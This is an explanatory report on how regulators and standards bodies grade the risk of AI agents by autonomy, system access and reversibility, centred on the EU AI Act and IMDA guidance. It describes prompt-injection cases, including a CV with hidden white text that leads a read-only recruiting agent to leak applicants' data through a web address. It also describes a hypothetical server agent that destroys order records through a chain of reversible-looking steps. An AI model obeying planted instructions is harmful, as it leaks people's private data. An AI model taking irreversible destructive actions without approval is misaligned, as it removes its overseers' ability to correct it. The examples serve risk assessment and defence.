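# How governments and standards bodies classify the risk of AI agents: autonomy, system access and reversibility

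## What is being classified when an AI agent is given a risk level?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that affect other systems. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket, whereas a chatbot can only suggest a train. Because agents change records, send messages, spend money and run code, governments and standards bodies have started to sort them by risk. A risk level is the resulting category, such as low, medium or high, and it determines which duties or safeguards apply.

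An AI agent's risk level depends on what the assessor was looking at, which may be the AI model inside the agent, the job the agent does, the permissions one company gave it, or a single action it is about to take.

There is also no consensus definition of "agent", according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), though most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts a blog post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, that uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over longer periods with little supervision. Other bodies use "agentic AI" for one agent or many. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the 68 definitions originally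 in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and "AI agent" is not among them. Agents fall under the Act's broader term "AI system", which covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy". Perhaps the most practical description, from a working group of government officials in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, is that a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step.

### The parts of an agent

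For example, a recruiter might ask an interview-scheduling agent to find an hour next week for each of three candidates to meet with the hiring manager.

The model, usually a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text), turns the request into a plan: read the manager's calendar, offer each candidate some times, wait for replies and book the slots. The instructions are text from the company that applies to every request, for instance that interviews happen in office hours and never more than four a day. Memory holds what the agent will need later, such as one candidate's request for a sign-language interpreter. The tools are its connections to the calendar and the mail server. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a tool to enter "Tuesday at ten" in somebody's calendar. Permissions determine what each tool may do, such as whose calendars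 the agent can open and whether it can only read them or also write to them.

An agent's tools are distinct from its permissions. An agent with a calendar tool cannot cancel meetings if its permission is read-only. IMDA classes permissions as "controls", along with guardrails (software that checks what the agent is doing) and rules that a person must approve certain steps. It also describes a newer kind of agent whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, so an assessor learns very little from a list of its tools.

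Errors can occur in any of these parts. The model may misread the request and plan the wrong thing, or it may call the right tool with the wrong date. A candidate's reply might also contain hidden text telling the agent to forward the manager's calendar to a stranger. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and it works because the agent uses the same model to read outside messages and its own instructions.

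### Autonomy, system access, reversibility and risk

Autonomy is how far an agent decides what to do without fixed instructions or human approval. The scheduler has little autonomy if it follows a written procedure and waits for the recruiter to approve each invitation, and more if it picks the slots and sends the invitations on its own judgement.

System access covers the data, tools and systems an agent can reach, and whether it can only read them or also change them. A related term, action space, means all the actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow.

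Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the effects of an action, how fully, how fast and at what cost. Much of this depends on things outside the software. The scheduler can move a meeting back in a second, but it cannot unsend an email to someone at another company, and deleting the file of a signed contract does not cancel the obligations the contract created.

These properties vary independently. IMDA gives the example of a software engineering agent. In one version, the agent decides for itself which files to search and read but can't write to any. In another, it browses the web and modifies files, but either a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure. The first version has more autonomy but less access. Nobody can say which is riskier without first deciding how much each property counts, and that requires solving the separate problem of how to grade them on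 a scale.

Risk itself has a fairly settled definition. The AI Act, in the European Commission's text, treats it as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be; IMDA calls it a function of likelihood and impact. In symbols:

risk = f(likelihood, impact)

where f rises with both. Neither definition specifies f, and the choice matters. Suppose the scheduler double-books a room about once a week, and also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of wiping the whole department's calendar. An assessor who multiplies likelihood by impact may rank those two harms one way, and an assessor who looks mainly at the worst case may rank them the other way.

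Autonomy, system access and reversibility affect an agent's risk level through two inputs, likelihood and impact. In IMDA's account, autonomy raises likelihood because an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to predict, while poor reversibility raises impact. Access to outside systems raises both, because the agent can take in untrusted data and its mistakes can affect those systems.

### Four things a framework can classify

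The first thing that can be classified is the model on which the agent runs. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are what developers usually build agents on. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The stricter class for models is "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, this class covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision. If the interview scheduler runs on a model above that threshold, the model is classed as "systemic risk" because of the computation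 used to train it, regardless of whether it is used to schedule interviews or write poems.

A second approach, use-based classification, sets the risk level by what a system is for and whom it affects, and gives less weight to its technical properties. The European Commission's overview of the AI Act describes four levels: banned practices, high risk, transparency risk and minimal risk. Recruitment is one of the areas on the high-risk list, but under this approach the scheduler is not high-risk. A worked example on the Commission's *Employment* page exempts a very similar tool, which reads calendars, proposes times, sends reminders and passes on requests for interpreters, because its purpose is "purely logistical" and it contributes nothing to choosing between candidates.

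The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider says it is for, judged from the provider's manuals, contracts and advertising. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and its materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose and the system becomes high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. A new brochure selling a scheduling agent as an all-purpose office assistant could therefore raise its risk level without any change to its code. Where several components work together, the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole.

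The third unit is a single deployment, meaning a particular agent in a particular company with a particular set of permissions. Cybersecurity agencies mostly assess risk this way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. One of its examples of excessive permission is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Two firms could buy the same scheduler for the same purpose, and one could connect it to three calendars while the other gave it access to every calendar and mailbox in the company. EU law would classify both deployments the same way, but a security team would consider the second riskier. The guidance has no named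 tiers for this, so the third answer, for the second firm, is only that the agent has far more access than the task needs.

IMDA reasons in a similar way about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that people use through chat applications. IMDA's advice concerns where and how to install the software. It recommends keeping OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data and out of mission-critical systems, and using several narrow agents rather than one with unrestricted access.

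The fourth answer is the single action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and match safeguards to the result. On this view the scheduler has no single risk level, because the level changes with each action. Moving an internal meeting is harmless and easy to reverse. Writing to a candidate falls under sending communications, which IMDA lists among the irreversible actions for which it suggests human approval, meaning that a person must agree before the agent proceeds.

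These answers are compatible because they are for different parties. The first concerns the company that trained the model, the second the company that sells the product, the third the company that installs it, and the fourth whoever supervises it at work. Problems arise when someone applies an answer meant for one party to a question faced by another. A vendor can truthfully tell a customer that its scheduler is not high-risk under EU law, but the customer still doesn't know whether connecting the scheduler to the chief executive's mailbox is safe.

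### What a risk level is for

Under the AI Act, a system's risk level determines which legal duties apply to it, and systems at the highest level are banned. High-risk systems need risk assessment, good-quality data, activity logs, documentation, clear information for the organisation using them, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. These duties have been postponed. According to the European Commission, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

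In other cases, the level determines how much review an agent gets before deployment. The pharmaceutical company MSD, a case study in IMDA's framework, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. The lowest levels get a light review, the middle levels an impact assessment, and the highest an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing.

A risk level can also determine whether a person must approve an action, or whether the agent should do the task at all. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used levels for both purposes when it assigned internal IT requests to an agent. It scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to regular audits. For another 30%, such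 as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

This is an unusually clear example of risk levels that have consequences. However, Dayos reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how good the levels are. Some of the boundaries also seem hard to maintain. "Access requests" are in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" are in the highest, although in many offices an access request leads directly to a permission modification.

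The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter than Dayos. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of what companies already use them for.

Of these documents, only the EU's AI Act is binding law. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can fine model providers who break it. The Commission says in its draft guidelines on classification that they will not be binding even once they are final, and it leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, as are IMDA's framework and the five-country security guidance, which tell organisations what they should consider. The AI Act classifies models and uses, while the voluntary documents focus most on deployments and actions, including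 an agent's permissions and whether its actions can be reversed.

### Two example agents

Two invented agents help to show how much turns on the choice of unit and criteria.

Agent A opens the applications for a vacancy, compares them with the job description and gives a recruiter a ranked list of applicants, with a short reason for each place. The recruiter reads the list and decides whom to interview. Agent A cannot change records or contact anyone. It is a borderline case of an agent because its tools only look things up and it affects the world only through the recruiter's decision.

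Agent B runs the servers of an online retailer. It watches for faults and heavy traffic, writes fixes, deploys them to the live shop and deletes data it judges the shop no longer needs. It does all of this at any hour, without asking for approval. A bad deployment could take the shop offline, and a bad deletion could destroy order records that exist nowhere else. Agent B makes no decisions about people, such as whom to hire, who gets credit or what someone is paid.

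Frameworks rank the two differently.

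## How are autonomy, system access and reversibility graded?

Most scales of autonomy derive from the levels used for self-driving cars, which suit cars much better than agents. There are fewer scales for system access and reversibility, and they are coarse, often with only three levels.

### Levels borrowed from cars

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, sorts cars into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much of the driving the car does. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains the levels to drivers in terms of who drives and who watches the road. Up to Level 2, the person does both. At Level 3, the car drives, but the person must stay ready to take over. At Level 4, the person is a passenger within certain areas, and at Level 5, everywhere.

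The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use almost the same scale for AI in general. It appears in their joint standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks and safeguards for general-purpose AI, lists the scale's six degrees of automation.

| SAE level for cars | ISO/IEC 22989 level for AI systems | Meaning of the ISO/IEC level |
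|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| 1: Driver assistance | Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| 2: Partial driving automation | Partial automation | Some sub-functions run automatically, under outside control |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | Conditional automation | The system performs a specific task while someone outside stands ready to take over |
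| 4: High driving automation | High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5: Full driving automation | Full automation | The system can do its entire mission without outside intervention |

The ladder works for cars because every car has the same job, and everyone knows roughly what driving includes. An agent's "mission" is whatever somebody asked for, so an assessor can move an agent up or down a level by redescribing its task. If the retailer's engineers tell Agent B to fix a slow checkout page and it does so alone, it has completed its entire mission, which is full automation. If the mission is to keep the shop running, and engineers still step in for two or three faults a year, the same agent on the same servers reaches only high automation.

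ISO/IEC also uses "autonomy" for something much rarer than unattended work: a system's ability to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, Agent B is not autonomous, because it cannot decide to stop running a shop and do something else. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out that the definition contradicts several others, in which someone else sets the goals beforehand. When regulators and companies talk about an agent's autonomy, they usually mean something closer to what ISO/IEC calls automation.

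*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the SAE levels to company IT systems. It replaces the places and conditions in which a self-driving car may operate with the range of situations for which a policy is valid. It also replaces the car's fallback to a state of minimal risk, such as stopping at the roadside, with a rollback to a stable state. At Level 2, the system recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and a human decides. At Level 3, it carries out actions of low or moderate importance by itself and escalates anything outside its domain. At Level 4, the highest, it also carries out highly critical actions, but only within set bounds and only if they satisfy a rule on reversibility.

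Agent B could hardly qualify for that Level 4, because it can delete order records that exist nowhere else and that no rollback can restore. It would rank at or near the top of most other scales, because they describe how much an agent does alone. This scale instead sets a condition that an agent must meet before anyone lets it work alone.

The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) has a simpler scale. The framework covers many properties of a system, from the people it affects to the data it uses, and grades "action autonomy" on four levels. At the lowest level, the system cannot act on its own output, and a person uses or ignores it. At the second, the system acts if a person agrees. At the third, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at the highest, it acts without human involvement. Agent A is at the lowest level and Agent B is at the highest. One advantage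 of this scale is that an assessor can usually find the level in the product's approval settings. However, it doesn't distinguish between a person who has an hour to veto an action and one who has half a second.

### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user. The user may be a human or another AI agent. The essay names five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It compares them by giving one imaginary agent the same research assignment at each level, a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

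At Level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work, and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search queries, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. The user can also take control of the agent's work at any moment.

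At Level 3 the agent leads but still consults the user about which literature to explore or whether a reference is reliable. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly. At Level 4 the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance when a website requires a password. The essay's test for telling these two levels apart is what the agent asks before writing the report. A Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the format, whereas a Level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation. At Level 5 the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

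Agent A closely resembles the Knight Institute essay's example of a Level 5 agent, which turns a request into a complete report. The recruiter hands over applications and gets back a finished ranking without being consulted in between. But on the OECD's scale Agent A has no autonomy of action, because it cannot do anything with its ranking. Both results are defensible, because the Knight Institute's scale concerns who took part in producing the output, while the OECD's concerns what happens to it afterwards.

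The top level also means different things on different scales. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation of the SAE levels, a Level 5 system can perform all tasks without oversight or control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks for agents, describes this scale and reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. On the Knight Institute's scale, a Level 5 agent is easy to build today, because a developer only has to remove the user's means of intervening.

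### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue mainly that autonomy is a design choice. With the same model, tools and environment, a developer can have the agent ask before every step or never ask. A very capable agent can therefore have low autonomy, and a weak one can run unsupervised on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but processes calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

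If they are right, nobody can determine an agent's autonomy from its model alone. A threshold based on training computation, for instance, would not show how autonomous an agent is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some supporting evidence from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of its longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably do not explain it.

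The same data suggest that users as well as developers determine how much autonomy an agent has. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together. A vendor's "Level 2" label would therefore no longer be accurate once a customer changed these settings.

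An older view in defence research ties autonomy to handling uncertainty without outside control. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) describes this tradition and quotes a 2007 claim by Huang and colleagues that autonomy cannot be separated from the mission and the complexity of the environment. On this view, the calculator agent is hardly autonomous, however long it runs, because it never encounters anything unexpected.

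For risk classification, it seems best to accept the essay's distinction but not to treat autonomy alone as a strong indicator of danger. In the essay's own example, a Level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a Level 4 agent needs one approval to do the same. The two are about equally risky if the user simply clicks "yes".

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply only to a given set of tools and environment, so adding a tool that can alter a database, for instance, would require a renewal.

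### Scales that mix autonomy with other properties

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the European think tank interface, also uses five levels but bases them on more factors: how general an agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and whether it works in a closed system, in limited domains or on the open web. The levels are meant to settle who pays when an agent causes harm. The brief draws on the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the company behind a self-driving system, rather than the person in the driving seat, is criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

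By analogy, users would carry most of the liability for agents at the lower levels, and developers would carry more of it at the higher ones. It is a little unclear where responsibility starts to shift, because the brief's summary puts this at Level 3 while its main text leaves Level 3 with the user. The brief also warns that if less control always meant less liability, users could deploy the most autonomous agents carelessly and expect not to be held liable. British cars need official authorisation before they may drive themselves, but agents have no equivalent, so the brief keeps some duty of care on the user at every level.

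The combined scale may be convenient for courts, because control, generality and access all affect what a user could have prevented. But it loses information when used to grade risk. The calculator agent has high autonomy and almost no access, so it has no obvious place on the scale. Two agents could also be at Level 4 for quite different reasons and need different safeguards.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* uses a more technical scale from earlier research. Its six levels run from systems that always give the same output for the same input, through systems that learn during operation, to systems that can modify or copy themselves. Every level above the second requires the system to be transparent, meaning that a supervisor can observe how it gets from inputs to outputs. Agents built on large language models are mostly opaque, and their outputs vary from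 one run to the next, so strictly speaking they do not fit any of the six levels.

### How to measure autonomy

One method is to score the code that connects a model to its tools and its user, as Cihon, Stein and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025). The scores reflect the impact the agent can have and the oversight the code provides for. An assessor can do this without running the agent, so it is inexpensive and poses no risk to a live system. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary check but object that code does not capture how user and agent interact. An assessor may see from the code that a user must approve an action, but not whether the user reviews requests carefully or approves them without reading them.

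"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes an "assisted evaluation". The assessor chooses a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent passes, it is Level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, as at Level 4, then advice, as at Level 3, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. The level at which it passes is its autonomy level.

This procedure fits poorly with the argument it is meant to support. The test measures the minimum help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on how capable the agent is. A poor agent whose developer lets it run unsupervised would fail the early rounds and receive a low autonomy level, yet it would still act unsupervised and make mistakes in the real world. A company that used the result to choose safeguards would give the fewest to an agent that especially needs them.

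Anthropic studied real usage rather than an artificial setting. It took 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its models, and had its model Claude rate each for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The two ratings often differed. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications, which is much of Agent B's job, scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

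These figures are the best available on what agents do in practice, but they probably understate the risk. In manual checks, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share of irreversible actions may well be higher in sales or finance. However, some of the calls that looked riskiest were probably security tests with no real victim.

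A small share per action can also be a large share per task. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability that a run of 100 actions contained at least one would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Irreversible actions presumably cluster in agents that write to customers or move money, so real actions are not independent. Anthropic could not check for this clustering because it had no reliable way to link its customers' separate calls into complete sessions.

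Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. A scale based only on approvals would rate this as a loss of oversight. Anthropic thinks these users have switched from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and it argues against rules that require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that position because it sells Claude Code, but the interruptions do suggest that people who stop approving each action may still be paying attention.

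### How to grade system access

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) contains one of the more detailed rubrics for companies that build their own agents. The rubric has low, medium and high grades for each of twelve dimensions, several of which describe access.

"System reach" runs from a single internal system, through several internal systems, to systems that cross domains or belong to third parties. One could add a grade below these for a sandbox, a sealed environment where an agent works on copies. Feng and colleagues suggest that even a Level 5 agent may be justifiable there, as long as its actions cannot affect anything outside. Moving from internal to external systems exposes the agent to untrusted data and also means the company can no longer repair damage by itself.

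In ARC, "action authority" is a separate dimension that runs from read-only or advisory work, through creating and changing content, to carrying out full transactions. The middle grade is rather wide, since it covers both drafting a new document and overwriting an old one. IMDA also distinguishes reading from writing. TinyFish reports in a post that the software company GitLab applies different controls to tool calls that read, write and delete. Separating deletion from writing is useful because a later edit can often correct a bad one, whereas a deletion may leave nothing to correct.

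ARC also grades the sensitivity of the data, from public to regulated or "crown-jewel", and the routes by which the data can leave. An agent with read-only access to a single system could still cause a company serious problems if that system held everybody's medical records.

All these grades depend on an assessor being able to list what the agent's tools do. This is easy for narrow tools, such as one that can only accept an order number and return a delivery date. A list of tools reveals little about an agent that controls a whole computer, so it makes sense to grade that agent by what its account can do. If the account can approve payments, the agent should get the grade for payments, even if its instructions mention only spreadsheets.

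### What it means to undo an action

ARC has three grades of reversibility: fully reversible, partially reversible, and irreversible or cascading. The last grade covers both actions that nobody can undo and actions whose effects spread. These are different problems, but a simple "undo" button can't fix either.

Reversibility is hard to grade mainly because an action can be technically reversible but have permanent effects. Technical reversal restores the previous state of a computer system, for instance by recovering a file or reinstalling yesterday's version of a website. If Agent B deploys a faulty checkout page, an engineer can put the old page back within minutes, but that doesn't recover the sales lost in the meantime.

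Financial reversal means getting money back, which normally requires someone else's cooperation. If an agent pays a supplier twice, the company can correct its own ledger at once, but the supplier or a bank has to return the payment. TinyFish notes that the repair depends on counterparties and clearing systems, which the agent's owner does not control.

Legal reversal means cancelling an obligation or restoring a right. An agent that accepts an offer by email may have bound its company to a contract, and a second email withdrawing the acceptance does not necessarily release the company. Social reversal is the hardest to define. If a recruitment agent sends rejections to the wrong twenty people, one of them may already have accepted another job even if the company apologises within the hour, and the others may think less of the company.

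An assessor who grades only whether an action can technically be undone will therefore rate many actions as safer than they are. The same assessor may also rate some actions as too risky, such as sending an internal message by mistake, which is technically permanent once colleagues have read it but can usually be fixed with a correction. Reversibility measures how long a harm lasts, so assessors also have to judge how severe it is.

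Time matters as well. Let W be the period during which somebody can still undo an action, D the time until anyone notices the mistake, and R the time that the repair takes. Undoing works only if

D + R < W.

The same action by the same software can be reversible in one company and irreversible in another. If a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, the time available to undo the deletion (W) is 30 days. That is long enough in an office where people open the file every morning, but not in an archive that people consult once a year. Agents tend to lengthen the time it takes someone to notice a mistake (D), because they work at night and take more actions than anyone reviews.

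### Why separate grades can mislead

An agent with read-only access can still cause permanent harm. Suppose the company gives Agent A a tool that opens web pages, so that it can look at applicants' online portfolios. All of its tools are still read-only. One applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the agent to open a web address with the other applicants' names and phone numbers added to the end. If Agent A follows the instruction, it requests the page, and the applicant's server records the full address, including the personal data.

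The leak cannot be reversed. The company's files are unchanged, so there is nothing to restore, and nobody can make the applicant forget what the server recorded. Even a tool named "read page" sends data when it makes a request. The leak needed private data, text from a stranger and a route to the outside. None of these looks alarming by itself, but removing any one would have prevented the leak. The applications and the CV's hidden text came with the job, so the practical place to intervene is the route out. ARC's separate dimension for the paths by which data can leave should catch this case, provided the assessor realises that a web page counts as one.

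Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. On Monday Agent B moves the only copy of a table of old orders into a trash folder that empties after 30 days. Anyone can move the table back. On Tuesday the disk is nearly full, so the agent shortens the folder's holding time to 12 hours, which anyone can also change back. By Wednesday morning the storage system has emptied the folder, and changing the setting back won't recover the orders.

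In terms of the inequality above, the second action reduced W for the first. Agent B never issued a delete command, so withholding its right to delete would not have helped. Human approval might not have helped either, because an engineer would have seen two requests a day apart, each correctly marked as reversible. To catch the problem, someone has to assess the actions as a sequence. ARC's "temporal coupling" dimension, which rises from isolated actions through chained workflows to continuous loops, indicates only that actions build on one another, not which combination is dangerous. Anthropic's 0.8% figure has the same limit, since both of Agent B's actions would count among the other 99.2%.

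Autonomy matters indirectly in both examples, because it determines how many steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work. If the agent had stopped for review every evening, its orders would still have been in the trash folder on Monday night, and a reviewer who knew the disk was full might have asked what would happen next.

### Formal standards for agents

The published standards that come closest to the subject do not set risk levels for agents. ISO/IEC 22989's stated scope is terminology and concepts. It defines an AI agent as anything automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of a goal, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. A later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), deals with the controllability of AI systems, including how a system moves from one state to another. It is useful for designing an off-switch or a rollback,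 but it does not rank agents by risk.

ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation, provides controls for AI systems in general. Liu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that general-purpose frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, are not designed for the problems that agents create, so they made their own rubric.

An undated entry in the catalogue of UNE, the Spanish standards body, lists an amendment to ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*, as an approved work item, an early stage of drafting. Judging by its title, the amendment will revise definitions and is unlikely to introduce risk levels. Committees do not usually publish working drafts, so a more ambitious project could exist without outsiders knowing much about it.

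Other standards bodies have worked on related questions. IEEE, the engineering association, published a standard in 2021 that defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, based on how well people can find out what a system is doing and why. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, issued baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 2025, which apply to everyone. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, are preparing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These will describe how providers can meet the duties for high-risk systems, but the Act itself determines which systems are high-risk.

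## Does the EU AI Act count autonomy, access or reversibility?

Under the EU AI Act, an agent's risk level depends mainly on what its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intends it for. An agent does not become high-risk because it works unsupervised, holds an administrator's password or does things that nobody can undo. However, the European Commission considers autonomy and reversibility when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, and autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether the model underneath an agent poses systemic risk.

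### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act has four risk levels. The minimal-risk level imposes practically no duties, and the duties at the transparency level mainly ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. Most of the debate about agents concerns the high-risk level, for which a system can qualify in two ways.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act this summer, narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. The new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety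 aspects of convenience, automation, performance and the like. But any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

An agent that manages the lifts in an office tower is probably not a safety component if it can only choose which lift answers which call, because a failure would just make people wait longer. If it can also override the door sensors, it probably is one, because a failure could injure someone. The amendment doesn't mention system access, but access matters indirectly here because it determines how bad a failure can be.

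Article 6(2) is the route to high-risk classification for stand-alone systems, which include most agents. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is also on that area's list, which the European Commission calls exhaustive in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. In critical infrastructure, the listed use is as a safety component, so an agent that answers billing questions for a water company has no listed use.

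### Intended purpose

The Commission describes the intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant" for systems on the Annex III route. A credit example in its draft shows how much this criterion leaves out.

A bank might run two agents. The lending agent reads companies' accounts, decides whether to lend them up to ten million euros, and pays the money out at night with no one watching. The overdraft agent can only look up past payments and suggest to a clerk whether a customer should have a €500 overdraft. Only the overdraft agent is high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals), and the draft leaves out tools that assess only companies, even when the owner personally backs the company's loan. Any of the scales for autonomy, access or reversibility would rank the lending agent as riskier.

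Classifying systems by purpose fits the Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A refused overdraft can hurt someone with no bargaining power, whereas a bank that lends badly to companies mostly loses its own money. It is also practical, because the provider has to classify a system before putting it on the market, when it knows what it is selling but not which permissions each customer will grant. If classification depended on permissions, it would have to wait until installation, and the same product could be high-risk in one office but not in another.

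Misuse does not change the classification either. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, so an agent stays in its category even if an outsider could easily trick it into doing something else.

However, a customer can change the classification. Under Article 25, a company that modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider with documentation and technical access unless it clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk.

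This rule works better for ordinary software than for agents. Turning a spreadsheet program into a recruitment tool takes some work, but a manager can turn a general office assistant into one by typing "rank these applicants". The draft does not settle whether one such instruction modifies the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may clarify this.

### Human approval, linked agents and broad marketing

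The Commission holds that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve everything the agent does, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. An agent built to rank job applicants has the same purpose even if a recruiter signs off on the ranking. Human oversight is also one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, under Article 14, so it makes little sense as a reason to exempt a system from those requirements.

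Under the Act, an agent whose user approves its work and an agent whose user only observes, which are two of the Knight Institute's five levels of autonomy, are equally high-risk if they have the same listed use. This seems sensible, since there is a good deal of evidence that people often approve things without reading them. But it also means that a provider does not improve its agent's classification by making the agent less autonomous.

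The draft also prevents providers from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a task among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results. The extracting agent might look harmless by itself, but the Commission would treat all three as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". It explicitly applies this to agentic systems that work through linked actions. An agent can be excluded only if it is separable and does not feed into the decision, such as one that books the interview room.

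This is harder to apply when nobody designed the combination. A customer might connect agents from three vendors, none of whom intended their product for recruitment. Presumably the customer then becomes the provider of the combined system under Article 25, but the draft's paragraph on linked systems does not specify this.

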